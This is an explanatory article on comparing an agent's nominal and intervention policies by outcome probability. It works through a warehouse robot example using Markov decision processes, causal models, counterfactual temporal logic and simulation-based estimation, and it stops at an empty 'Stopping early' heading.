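# Comparing an agent's nominal policy with an intervention policy by the probability of outcomes

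## Policies, runs and the probability of an outcome

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that can operate a computer. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each situation. Many practical questions about agents compare the nominal policy, which the agent follows if nobody changes anything, with an intervention policy, which would replace it from a stated moment on. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a slower driving routine would reduce collisions, or whether it would have prevented last Tuesday's collision.

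A run is one recorded or simulated sequence of states and actions, also called a path, trajectory or episode. An outcome is a condition that a run either meets or fails, such as reaching the goal within ten steps without a collision. The effect of the change in policy is the outcome's probability under the intervention policy minus its probability under the nominal policy.

The tools for this comparison come from verification, reinforcement learning and causal inference, which developed mostly separately. Researchers in verification compute how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a written specification. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, uses the same states, actions and policies. Causal inference defines what it means to change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes its models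 as a generalization of the equations that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, combined verification and causal inference in a single logic, because older logics could only check a system whose policy was already fixed. They use the word "nominal" neutrally. In one of their experiments the nominal policy is deliberately the more dangerous of the two, and in another it is the well-trained one.

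### A robot and three aisles

A robot has to cross three aisles of a warehouse, and it can cross each one fast or slowly. It bumps something with probability 0.10 on a fast crossing and 0.04 on a slow one. The crossings are independent, and the robot always continues after a bump. Its nominal policy is to drive fast in every aisle, and the intervention policy is to drive slowly in all of them. The outcome of interest is a run with no bumps.

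At fast speed the robot gets through one aisle cleanly with probability 0.9. Independent probabilities multiply, so the two policies give

always fast: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9³ = 0.729

always slow: 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.96³ ≈ 0.885

The effect of the change is 0.885 − 0.729 = 0.156. In a thousand runs, slow driving would yield about 156 more clean ones. The same arithmetic gives a probability to every possible number of bumps:

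| Bumps in the run | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.885 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |

The size of the effect depends on the outcome as well as the policies. If the warehouse manager accepts one bump per run, the relevant probabilities are 0.972 and 0.995, and the effect shrinks to 0.023.

A policy is a rule for choosing moves, so unlike a fixed list of moves, it can respond to what has happened so far. For example, a robot might drive fast until it first bumps something and slowly from then on. Its chance of a clean run is 0.729, the same as if it always drove fast, because it slows down only after a bump. Its chance of two or more bumps falls from 0.028 to about 0.011.

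### How a policy turns a model into a chain

The probabilities for three independent crossings are easy to calculate by hand. The general tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the present state and action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The state is the robot's position, and in each state the robot can move in one of four directions or carry out a task. Choosing "east" may take it one square east, but with some probability a navigation component fails and the robot ends up to the north.

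In the aisle example, each state consists of the number of aisles crossed and the number of bumps so far. There are ten states, from "none crossed, no bumps" to "three crossed, three bumps". In the six states where aisles remain, the robot has two actions. From "one crossed, no bumps", driving fast leads to "two crossed, no bumps" with probability 0.90 and to "two crossed, one bump" with probability 0.10.

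An MDP alone doesn't determine the probability of a clean run, because it doesn't specify which action the robot takes. A fixed policy gives each state a single set of probabilities for the next state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. This is also true of random policies. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its speed at each aisle bumps something there with probability 0.07, so it gets through all three aisles cleanly with probability 0.93³, about 0.804.

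In a chain, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under the nominal policy, the run whose only bump is in aisle two has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that meet it. The robot has eight possible runs, since it either bumps or doesn't in each of the three aisles, and three of those runs have exactly one bump. Each of the three has probability 0.081, so the probability of exactly one bump is 3 × 0.081 = 0.243, as in the table.

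Any single endless run usually has probability zero. The standard construction, which *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) uses, therefore starts by assigning a probability to each set of endless runs that share a finite beginning. These values determine the probabilities of the other sets of interest. The probability of reaching a target, for example, is the probability of the set of runs that reach it. Endless runs can make an outcome useless for comparing policies. If the aisle robot's round never stops, the robot will eventually bump something with probability 1 at either speed, so slowing down has no effect on the probability of that outcome.

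Some policies depend on more of the run than its present state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) defines a policy as a rule that takes the whole run so far and returns probabilities for the next action. Every such policy still gives each outcome a probability, but the chain's states may need to include the relevant history. For example, the policy of the robot that slows down after its first bump would need a memory if the state were only the robot's position, but it needs none when the state also includes the bump count.

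Whether a real system is an MDP therefore depends a good deal on what the modeller puts in the state. If a bump can knock a box into the next aisle, the crossings are no longer independent, and the state has to include the box. The agent often cannot see the whole state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats this as normal for an agent in the physical world and uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives partial observations and keeps a belief about the hidden state.

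Verification tools mostly use MDPs to find the highest probability of reaching a target that any policy can achieve, which Brázdil and colleagues describe as the standard task. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute this probability by repeated approximation. In the aisle example, slow is the safer choice at every aisle, so always choosing it gives the highest achievable chance of a clean run, 0.885. Comparing two given policies is simpler because it doesn't require a search through the others.

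### Equations, noise and the replacement of a policy

An MDP specifies how likely each next state is, but not how that state comes about. A structural causal model (SCM) describes this mechanism with a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise represents everything outside the model and has its own probability distribution. Once the noise values are fixed, the equations determine all the other variables.

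Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a very small SCM. Somebody rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum and their difference. The dice are the noise, and the two equations are an addition and a subtraction. For the robot, each aisle needs one equation for the speed and one for the bump:

speed = fast

bump = yes if U < r(speed), otherwise no

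Here U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each aisle, and r is the risk at each speed, 0.10 for fast and 0.04 for slow. A low U means an awkward aisle, perhaps with a pallet sticking out. Other equations would give the same two risks, and the probability of a clean run is the same whichever equation is right.

Changing the policy means replacing the first equation with "speed = slow" and leaving the bump equation and the distribution of U unchanged. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) define a policy intervention this way in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, and include policies that react to the state or choose at random. They trace the basic idea to the economists Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold in 1960, and credit Judea Pearl with the general treatment.

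Changing only the speed equation assumes something about the world, namely that the other equations stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption autonomy in *Causal Inference*. It could be false for the robot. If the warehouse staff step out more boldly in front of a slow robot, the bump equation changes too, and 0.04 is wrong.

The dice example shows how replacing an equation differs from learning a value. The chance that the difference is zero is 1 in 6. Someone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference is certainly zero. If someone instead tampers with the scoreboard so that the sum always reads 2, this doesn't affect the dice, and the chance of a zero difference is still 1 in 6.

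### Three questions about driving slowly

Ordinary speech runs together several questions about the robot that an SCM keeps apart.

The question "What tends to accompany slow driving in the records?" is about association. We cannot answer it from the robot's own records, because the robot never drives slowly under the nominal policy. But suppose the warehouse also kept records of an older robot with a human driver, who slowed down mainly when the aisles were crowded. The slow crossings in those records could easily have more bumps than the fast ones, even if slowing down prevents bumps, because crowding both makes the driver slow down and makes bumps more likely.

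Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a clinic where this kind of reversal is complete. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4. A patient on B recovers only if it is below a lower limit, say 0.3, so nobody does worse on A than on B. In the records, nobody on A recovers, since all of them are above 0.8, while 37.5% of the patients on B do. But if everyone received A, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received B. Someone who read the records without knowing how the physicians chose would pick the worse treatment, and more records of the same kind would only make them more confident.

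The probability of the outcome if someone switches the robot to slow now, with all later chance still open, is an interventional probability. For the robot it is 0.885, because 0.10 and 0.04 are by stipulation the risks that each speed produces. Estimates taken from records aren't guaranteed to be the risks that actions produce, even when they are put in the form of an MDP. The same authors describe an inventory in which a hidden factor affects both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. When the stockroom is empty and the manager orders nothing, the records show it full the next day with probability 0.1. If a new policy imposes "order nothing" on an empty stockroom, the probability is 0.82. The two differ because the manager leaves an empty stockroom unfilled only when the hidden factor is absent, which happens one day in ten. The model is contrived, but the lesson applies to real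 data. Either set of probabilities defines a valid MDP, but only the MDP built from interventions predicts what will happen under the new policy.

Suppose that on Tuesday the robot drove fast and bumped a pallet in aisle two, and we ask what would have happened had it driven slowly. Because the question is about that run, with the pallet where it was, we must first infer from the run what the noise could have been. The answer, which need not be 0.885, is a counterfactual probability: the probability that a recorded run would have met the outcome under another policy, given the chance events that shaped the run.

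Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which the two probabilities differ as much as possible. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. Switching to tails for the next flip wouldn't improve your chances, since either call wins half the time. But the flip you lost came up tails, so calling tails on that flip would have won you the $10,000.

The coin is an easy case because the result reveals the noise completely, whereas the robot's bump reveals only part of it. Thousands of randomized crossings would give precise estimates of the risks of 0.10 and 0.04. But no single crossing is both fast and slow, so no experiment of this kind can show how often a crossing that went wrong at high speed would also have gone wrong at low speed. Wang and colleagues explain that counterfactual quantities in general depend on how the same individual's results under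 the two treatments are related, which even a randomized trial does not reveal. The 2021 chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues proves a broader theorem about what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. For almost all SCMs, data from one rung do not determine the answers to questions on the rungs above it. Any answer about Tuesday therefore depends on the choice of bump equation, even though that choice made no difference to the 0.885.

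## Stating the question: two policies, one outcome and the moment of change

Someone who asks whether the robot would do better driving slowly still has to specify which policy to compare with, which outcome to measure, how many aisles to include, and whether the switch happens now or happened in the past. Kazemi and colleagues designed their logic, PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic), so that a computer could check statements of this kind. It is just as useful for writing them precisely, because a formula is meaningless unless it specifies all of these choices.

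### Outcomes with deadlines

A temporal logic builds outcomes from labels on states and operators about time. For the robot, let "clean" label every state with no bumps so far, and let "done" label the states in which all three aisles are behind it. One step is one crossing, so a run starts at time 0 and finishes at time 3, and the robot stays put after that. The main operators are:

- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some time from a to b.
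- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every time from a to b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some time from a to b, and φ holds at every time before that.

The formula G[0,3] clean describes a clean run. Since bumps never go away, F[3,3] clean describes the same runs. Operators can also be nested. In one of Kazemi and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to find a key, open a door and then reach a goal, which they write as F[1,j](key and F[1,k](door and F[1,m] goal)). Each inner time interval is counted from when the agent completes the previous step.

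For an agent that must reach a goal within ten steps and avoid an unsafe region on the way, Kazemi and colleagues write (not unsafe) U[0,10] goal. The same pattern for the robot, clean U[0,3] done, does not guarantee a clean run, because "until" requires "clean" only before the finish. A run whose single bump comes in the last aisle still satisfies it. Under the fast policy, the formula has probability 0.9² = 0.81, while the probability of a clean run is 0.729. The correct formula is clean U[0,3] (clean and done).

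### The moment of change

Older probabilistic logics have an operator P≥p(φ), which is true if φ has probability at least p. PCFTL replaces it with

I@t.P≥p(φ)

which is true if φ would have had probability at least p, had somebody made change I t steps back. Here I is the replacement of one policy by another, and the new policy stays in force from that moment on. The symbol ∅ stands for no change, and P=?(φ) asks for the probability itself. Whether a formula is true depends on the MDP, the nominal policy and a recorded run, which can be as short as a single state. The number t counts back from the last state of that run.

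With t = 0 and no change of policy, the operator gives an ordinary probability. For example, ∅@0.P=?(G[0,3] clean) is 0.729 at the start of the robot's round. Kazemi and colleagues prove that every formula of the older logic PCTL* has an equivalent that uses the operator in this way.

When t = 0 and there is a change, the operator gives an interventional probability for future steps. For example, slow@0.P=?(G[0,3] clean) is 0.885. No recorded step comes after the change, so there is no noise to infer. *DoTime* (2026), a generator of artificial time series with known causal answers, also treats forward-looking comparisons this way. It draws fresh noise for the changed series, so the changed and unchanged series start to differ at the first step.

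When t is above 0, the operator applies the intervention t steps back in a recorded run. Tuesday's run has four states, one at the start and one after each aisle, so its start is three steps back. The formula slow@3.P=?(G[0,3] clean) therefore gives the probability that Tuesday's run would have been clean if the robot had driven slowly from the start, under the same random factors.

Two conventions are easy to get wrong. A run of n states begins n − 1 steps back, not n. Time inside φ is counted from the moment of the change, not from the present, so someone who wants to know only whether φ would hold now has to write F[t,t] φ.

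If t is above 0 and nothing changes, the model reproduces the recorded run. On Tuesday's run, ∅@3.P=?(G[0,3] clean) is 0, because the robot bumped something.

The horizon can also extend past the end of the record. Suppose the robot has crossed two aisles fast and cleanly and has one to go. Under the bump equation used earlier, any crossing that is clean at high speed would also have been clean at low speed, so the two policies have the same outcome over the recorded aisles. But G[0,3] includes the third aisle, which the robot has not yet crossed, so the ordinary risks apply there. The probability of a clean run is 0.90 with ∅@2 and 0.96 with slow@2. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that avoids an obstacle in both the recorded and the imagined run. Earlier methods stopped at the end of the record and would have rated the two policies equally safe, even if one was heading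 for the obstacle.

The last operator takes a difference:

Δ(I₁, I₀)@t.P≥p(φ)

This is true if the probability of φ with change I₁ minus its probability with change I₀ is at least p, where p ranges from −1 to 1. Kazemi and colleagues write the two changes as superscripts. Similar operators compare expected rewards instead.

### From English to formulas and back

The first three questions below are from Kazemi and colleagues, in slightly different words. The others concern the aisle robot.

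| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| If we switch policies now, will the agent reach the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.95? | I@0.P≥0.95(F[0,10] goal) |
| Is the new policy safer than the old one from here on? | Δ(I, ∅)@0.P>0(G[a,b] safe) |
| Had we switched at the beginning of this n-state run, would the signal have stayed below its limit for 20 steps with probability at least 0.99? | I@(n−1).P≥0.99(G[0,20] signal below limit) |
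| Will the robot have a clean run with probability at least 0.8 if we leave it alone? | ∅@0.P≥0.8(G[0,3] clean) |
| Would slowing down now make a clean run at least ten percentage points more likely? | Δ(slow, ∅)@0.P≥0.1(G[0,3] clean) |
| Had the robot driven slowly all through Tuesday's run, would a clean run have been more likely than not? | slow@3.P>0.5(G[0,3] clean) |
| What if it had slowed down only after the first aisle? | slow@2.P>0.5(G[0,2] clean) |

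At the start of a round, leaving the robot alone fails the 0.8 test with a probability of 0.729, and slowing it down passes the ten-point test with 15.6 points.

Translating back into English is a good check on a formula. Kazemi and colleagues propose a "regret monitor", which asks whether a new policy would have reached safety level p in cases where the old one failed to:

∅@t.P<p(G[a,b] safe) → I@t.P≥p(G[a,b] safe)

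Read literally, this is an "if … then" statement, which is true whenever the "if" part is false, so it is true on every run where the old policy did fine. That suits a standing requirement, but a monitor meant to count missed opportunities would also count all the good runs. Replacing the arrow with "and" excludes those runs.

Another of their formulas places one comparison inside another:

I@t.P=?(F[k,k](not φ and Δ(J, ∅)@0.P>0(F[1,H] φ)))

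The inner part of the formula describes a state where φ fails and where switching to policy J would make φ more likely to hold again within H steps than carrying on would. The outer part concerns the probability of such a state k steps after the earlier change I. Inside the brackets, ∅ means carrying on with the policy introduced by I, not the original one. The syntax allows nested formulas like this, but Kazemi and colleagues leave them out of their sampling tests because the number of samples grows exponentially with the depth of nesting.

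### Average, conditional and individual effects

Causal inference has standard names for differences of this sort. Let Y be 1 if a run meets the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected value of Y is the outcome's probability. For one fixed set of noise values, the individual treatment effect is Y under I₁ minus Y under I₀. Nobody observes the noise, so Kazemi and colleagues average over the noise values that fit a recorded run v:

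individual effect = E(Y with I₁, noise inferred from v) − E(Y with I₀, noise inferred from v)

average effect = E(Y with I₁) − E(Y with I₀)

conditional effect = E(Y with I₁, given V = v) − E(Y with I₀, given V = v)

In the conditional effect, V can be any variable across which the effect might differ. For an MDP, the sensible choice of V is the state in which the change happens.

When t = 0, the operator Δ is a conditional effect because it compares the policies from the last state of the record. (The journal article has a general t here, but the argument requires t = 0, as in the preprint by Kazemi and Paoletti.) When t > 0, Δ is an individual effect.

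PCFTL has no formula for the unconditional average effect, because it evaluates every formula on a recorded run, which contains at least one state, and that state fixes where the comparison starts. To get the average, one has to compute the conditional effect for each possible starting state and weight it by how often that state occurs. If the robot always starts with three aisles ahead of it, the conditional and average effects are both 0.156. But if 30% of its rounds involve only the last aisle, where slowing down gains 0.06, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.156 + 0.3 × 0.06 ≈ 0.127.

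Individual effects can mislead an investigator who reviews only failed runs. If the record covers the whole horizon, the nominal policy's probability of success on that run is either 0 or 1. It is 0 on a failed run, so no alternative can do worse, and even a reckless policy might look like an improvement. No alternative can do better on a successful run, where the probability is already 1. The individual effects average to the overall effect only when the runs are a fair sample of the nominal policy's behavior, including its successes.

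### Which policy counts as nominal

The operator Δ subtracts one policy's probability from another's, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of proposal.

The deployed system is the natural baseline for an operator deciding whether to replace it, because the effect then measures what switching would change. It is usually also the policy with the most records. However, if the deployed policy is poor, any replacement will look better than it would against a stronger baseline. A robot that slows down in just one aisle has a 0.778 chance of a clean run, which is 0.049 higher than under the fast policy but still far below the 0.885 that slow driving achieves.

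If the agent is taking over a job from people, the public will reasonably want to know how it compares with them. This comparison requires writing the human's behaviour as a policy over the same states, which can be awkward. For example, the warehouse's human driver slowed down in crowded aisles, but the robot's ten-state model doesn't include crowding, so the modeller would have to add it to make the comparison meaningful.

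Inaction is the usual baseline for asking whether an agent does harm at all. A parked robot never bumps into anything, so its probability of G[0,3] clean is 1, the highest possible, and slow driving has an effect of −0.115. If the outcome also requires the robot to finish, as in clean U[0,3] (clean and done), the parked robot has probability 0 and the effect of slow driving is +0.885. When inaction is the baseline, the outcome should therefore include finishing the job.

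Comparing the agent's policy with the best known policy measures how far it falls short. For example, the fast policy has an effect of −0.156 compared with always driving slowly. This standard is demanding and useful for spotting complacency, but the baseline changes whenever somebody finds a better policy, so results from different years may not be comparable.

Questions about the past allow less freedom, because the recorded run came from a particular policy and the inference about the run's noise has to use that policy. We can still choose any two changes in Δ. For example, we can ask whether slow driving or the human driver would have done better on Tuesday, even though neither was in charge.

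Kazemi and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, which pick a single action in each state, and say this loses no generality. The restriction doesn't change the best achievable probability in an MDP, but it does matter when comparing two given policies. The robot that tosses a coin to choose its speed has a 0.804 chance of a clean run, which no deterministic policy in the ten-state model gives. Making the coin toss part of the state solves this, because the robot can then read the result and follow a fixed rule.

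### Horizon, starting state and scale

The effect of slow driving depends strongly on how many crossings the outcome covers:

| Crossings | Clean, fast | Clean, slow | Difference | Bump risk, fast ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.060 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.885 | 0.156 | 2.35 |
| 15 | 0.206 | 0.542 | 0.336 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1.02 |

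The difference peaks at 15 crossings and then shrinks, because over a long enough stretch both policies almost certainly bump something. Someone could therefore make slow driving look pointless by choosing a horizon of one crossing or a hundred. It is safest to take the horizon from the task, such as a round or a shift, and to fix it before computing anything. The horizon also has to be long enough for delayed harm to show up. For long horizons, the number of bumps is often a better outcome to use than whether there were any.

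The time bounds count steps of the model, not minutes. In the aisle model, slow and fast crossings both take one step, so a deadline can't account for the extra time slow driving takes unless the state includes a clock.

The gain from slowing down also depends on the starting state. After one clean aisle it is only 0.96² − 0.9² ≈ 0.112, and after a bump it is zero, because a clean run is no longer possible. The timing of the switch matters too. Measured from the start of the round, the chance of a clean run is 0.829 if the robot slows down after the first aisle and 0.778 if it slows down after the second. With t = 0 the switch always happens immediately, so anyone evaluating a planned delay has to write it into the intervention policy ("fast in aisle one, slow afterwards").

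Another choice is whether to use a threshold or a difference in probability. A threshold such as P≥0.95 suits a requirement that a system has to meet regardless of what it replaces, while a difference suits a decision about whether to switch policies. The two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. A policy that raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.10 is a clear improvement but would still be unacceptable under most requirements. If a policy lowers the chance from 0.999 to 0.99, it still passes a threshold of 0.95, even though failure becomes ten times as common.

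The remaining choice is between an absolute difference and a ratio. Slow driving cuts the chance of at least one bump from 0.271 to 0.115, which is a difference of 0.156 or a reduction of 57%. A manager needs the difference to weigh bumps against lost time. Ratios are more informative about rare harms, since a fall in risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 is tenfold but the difference is only 0.0009. However, a ratio depends on whether one counts bad runs or clean runs. Slow driving cuts bad runs by 57% but raises clean runs by only 21%, while the difference is 0.156 either way, apart from its sign. A ratio is also undefined when the baseline risk is zero, as it is for the parked robot. It seems best to report both probabilities and let readers compute the comparison they need.

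PCFTL has an operator for differences but none for ratios. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) introduced a logic that can express ratios, PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*. PHL can multiply a probability by a constant before comparing it with another. They use this to express differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one entry in a database barely affects the probability of any answer. For the robot, PHL could express "fast driving more than doubles the risk of a bump", which is true over three aisles, since 0.271 is more than twice 0.115.

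### Searching over policies

PCFTL compares two policies that are already chosen, so it can't express "no policy does better than slow driving" or "some policy achieves 0.95". These statements are probabilistic hyperproperties, which relate several policies or several sets of runs to one another. In PHL one can write "for all policies" and "there exists a policy". Dimitrova and colleagues use it, for example, to ask whether moving into the opposite lane when a car is coming raises the probability of an accident. They write that there exist two policies that differ only in whether the driver makes that move, and compare their accident probabilities. Another of their formulas requires that replacing precise sensors with cheaper ones never lowers the chance of reaching a goal by more than ε, whichever policy the robot starts from.

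Because PHL can express so much, no algorithm can decide every PHL formula. Dimitrova and colleagues offer two partial methods. One tries to prove a statement about all policies by testing it against combined policies that have more information than the separate ones would. The other looks for counterexamples among policies with limited memory. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) extends a rival logic called HyperPCTL in the same direction and reaches the same negative result, but both logics become decidable if the policies use neither memory nor chance. PCFTL avoids the problem because its policies are fixed in advance. Kazemi and colleagues show that it is decidable and that the computation required grows polynomially with the size of the Markov chain, though far faster with the length of the formula.

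Much of the difficulty disappears if a formula only compares probabilities. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) shows that algorithms can decide such comparisons even over all policies, often in polynomial time. Once the policies are fixed, each probability can be computed separately on the original MDP, without following two runs side by side. One example is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one: flip twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. In the example, the probability of one face can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, and this variation is modelled as a policy. The paper's program found that the method's two outcomes need not be equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1.

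According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), Kobialka and colleagues compute the smallest change to an existing policy that makes it reach desirable states with high probability. The changed policy could then serve as the intervention policy in a PCFTL comparison.

As Kazemi and colleagues point out, hyperproperties can express everything that PCFTL can with t = 0, and more. But they can't be used to reason back from a recorded run. PHL evaluates two policies on two copies of the MDP whose chance events are independent. If the fast robot meets a pallet in one copy, the slow robot is no more likely to meet one in the other, so PHL can't be used to ask about the same pallet under both policies.

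### Looking back without probabilities

Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, look back at recorded runs but don't use probabilities. They build on the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" means roughly that B holds in the situations most similar to the actual one in which A holds. "B might have been true" requires B to hold in only some of those situations. In their version, the situations are infinite runs, and one run is further from the recorded run than another if it makes all the same changes to the recorded run and more.

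Finkbeiner and Siber's main example is an elevator that keeps moving between the bottom and middle floors of a three-floor building. If it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor. It might have got there two steps after the start, but it would not necessarily have done so, because the double move could equally well have come later. Lewis assumed that any two situations can be ranked by similarity, but runs that differ from the recorded run in different places often can't be. His definitions therefore give the wrong answer about both whether the elevator might and whether it would have reached the top in two steps. Finkbeiner and Siber added new versions of "would" and "might" that also work for unranked runs, and proved that a computer can check them on any run that ends in a repeating loop.

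For the robot, the verdict depends on what counts as similar. If only the speeds count, every slow run is equally close to Tuesday's, with or without a bump. We can then conclude that the run might have been clean, but not that it would have been. If bumps count as well, the closest slow run is the one with the same bump in aisle two, and the verdict is that the robot would still have bumped the pallet. Neither verdict uses the risks of 0.10 and 0.04. Kazemi and colleagues object that this approach alters the recorded run without regard to the model that generated it. That is slightly too strong, since the elevator example considers only runs that the elevator could produce. But the approach selects among those runs by similarity alone, regardless of how likely each one is.

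The 2023 logic doesn't allow one counterfactual inside another. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) removes that restriction and adds an operator for what an agent knows, and the extended logic is still decidable for systems with finitely many states. Its example is a job applicant who receives an offer only if their attributes match the recruiter's preference. A rejected applicant who can see that preference after the decision knows which attributes would have won the offer, while one who can't see it knows only that they should have done something differently.

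## Comparing policies forward in time with a model or simulator

If we can run both policies as often as we like in a model or simulator, we can answer an interventional question mostly by computation. We can calculate the outcome's probability under each policy exactly if the model is small. Otherwise, we can estimate it from repeated runs, with a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

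### Exact calculation

For the aisle robot, it is easiest to start at the end of the round and work backwards. Let v(k) be the probability of a clean run when the robot has k aisles left and no bumps so far. Then v(0) = 1 and

v(k) = (1 − r) × v(k − 1)

where r is the risk at the speed the policy chooses. At fast speed this gives 0.9, 0.81 and finally 0.729. The same works in any MDP. The probability of meeting the outcome from one state is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is under the policy. If the outcome has a deadline, the calculation takes one pass per step. If it has none, the relations between states form a system of equations to solve. Doing this for each policy and subtracting gives the effect from every starting state at once, with no sampling error.

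The difficulty is the number of states. If the robot's state also has to record whether each of 20 boxes is in the way, the ten states become 10 × 2²⁰, or more than ten million. Sampling works much better here, because a simulated run visits only a few states and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the total number of states.

Sampling requires a working program for each policy. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write that program from a plain request. In its test case, a trained policy controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. A user can ask how a simple on-off controller would do instead, and the system writes the controller as code and runs it forward in the simulator. A separate language model checks the code against the request. This seems a sensible precaution, because if the code has a bug, the simulator can return a precise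 result for a policy the user didn't ask about.

### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives a safe number of runs without any knowledge of the true probability. Suppose n independent results all lie between a and b and have true mean μ. Then

P(|average − μ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ² / (b − a)²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error probability α and solving for n gives

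n = (b − a)² × ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

A clean run of the robot scores 1 and any other run scores 0, so b − a = 1. To get within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence, we use δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05. The formula gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. Getting within 0.01 with the same confidence takes 18,445 runs.

We can estimate the effect of the change by running the policies in pairs and subtracting the fast robot's score from the slow robot's. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so b − a is now 2, (b − a)² is 4, and the same precision requires 2,952 pairs.

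These numbers are high because the bound has to hold for any results in the range, however scattered. The usual alternative is the normal approximation, which uses the actual variance:

n = 1.96² × variance / δ²

A single clean-or-not score has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.198 for the fast robot and 0.102 for the slow one. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum, 0.300, and 461 pairs are enough. In practice the tester has to estimate the variance from the runs, and the approximation is poor when there are few runs or the outcome is rare.

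### Running both policies on the same random numbers

A simulator can run two policies on the same random draws, which isn't possible in a real warehouse. This is called coupling. For the aisle robot, the simulator draws one number U, uniform between 0 and 1, for each aisle and uses it for both speeds. The fast robot bumps something if U is below 0.10, and the slow robot does if U is below 0.04.

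Now the slow robot never bumps anything in an aisle that the fast one crosses cleanly, so the difference in scores is never −1. It is 1 with probability 0.156 and otherwise 0, which gives a variance of 0.156 × 0.844 ≈ 0.131. The normal approximation then requires 203 pairs instead of 461. The general rule is

variance of difference = variance₁ + variance₀ − 2 × covariance

so coupling helps when the two policies tend to succeed and fail on the same draws. It can also backfire. If the slow robot uses 1 − U in place of U, its bad luck falls where the fast robot's luck is good. The variance rises to 0.317 and the number of pairs to 488.

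Hoeffding's inequality doesn't capture the gain from coupling, because it uses only the range of the data. Coupling makes large differences rarer but generally not impossible, so the range is still −1 to 1. The bound can even require more runs with coupling than without it. If the runs are independent, we can treat each policy's runs as separate terms with a range of 1, and 1,476 runs of each policy are enough. We can't do this with coupled pairs, so the bound still requires 2,952 of them. If we can prove that one policy never does worse than the other on the same draws, as with U here, the range is 0 to 1 and 738 pairs are enough.

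Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a far messier simulator, an economy of 100 households with a government that learns its own tax policy. Sharma compared governments with and without the option of a universal basic income, running both on the same 22 random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. The option lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. With pairing, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes both a decrease and an increase. The correlation between paired results was between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the measure and on what the government was trained to maximize. These results come from one simulator, and the results of other pairs of policies could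 easily be less correlated.

Giving both policies the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same random events. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two agents with neural networks of different sizes. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two programs are at different points in the sequence when the task begins. Using separate streams of random numbers for the agent and the environment fixes this. Separate streams may not be enough for the aisle robot if its slow routine makes an extra random sensor check in each aisle, because the extra draws can shift the later ones. Fixing each aisle's U in advance is safest. Similar problems arise with language models when they choose words at random.

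Coupling changes only the precision of a forward comparison. The effect is 0.156 whether the robots share U, use opposite numbers or run independently, because each robot's own risks are the same in all three cases.

### Stopping early

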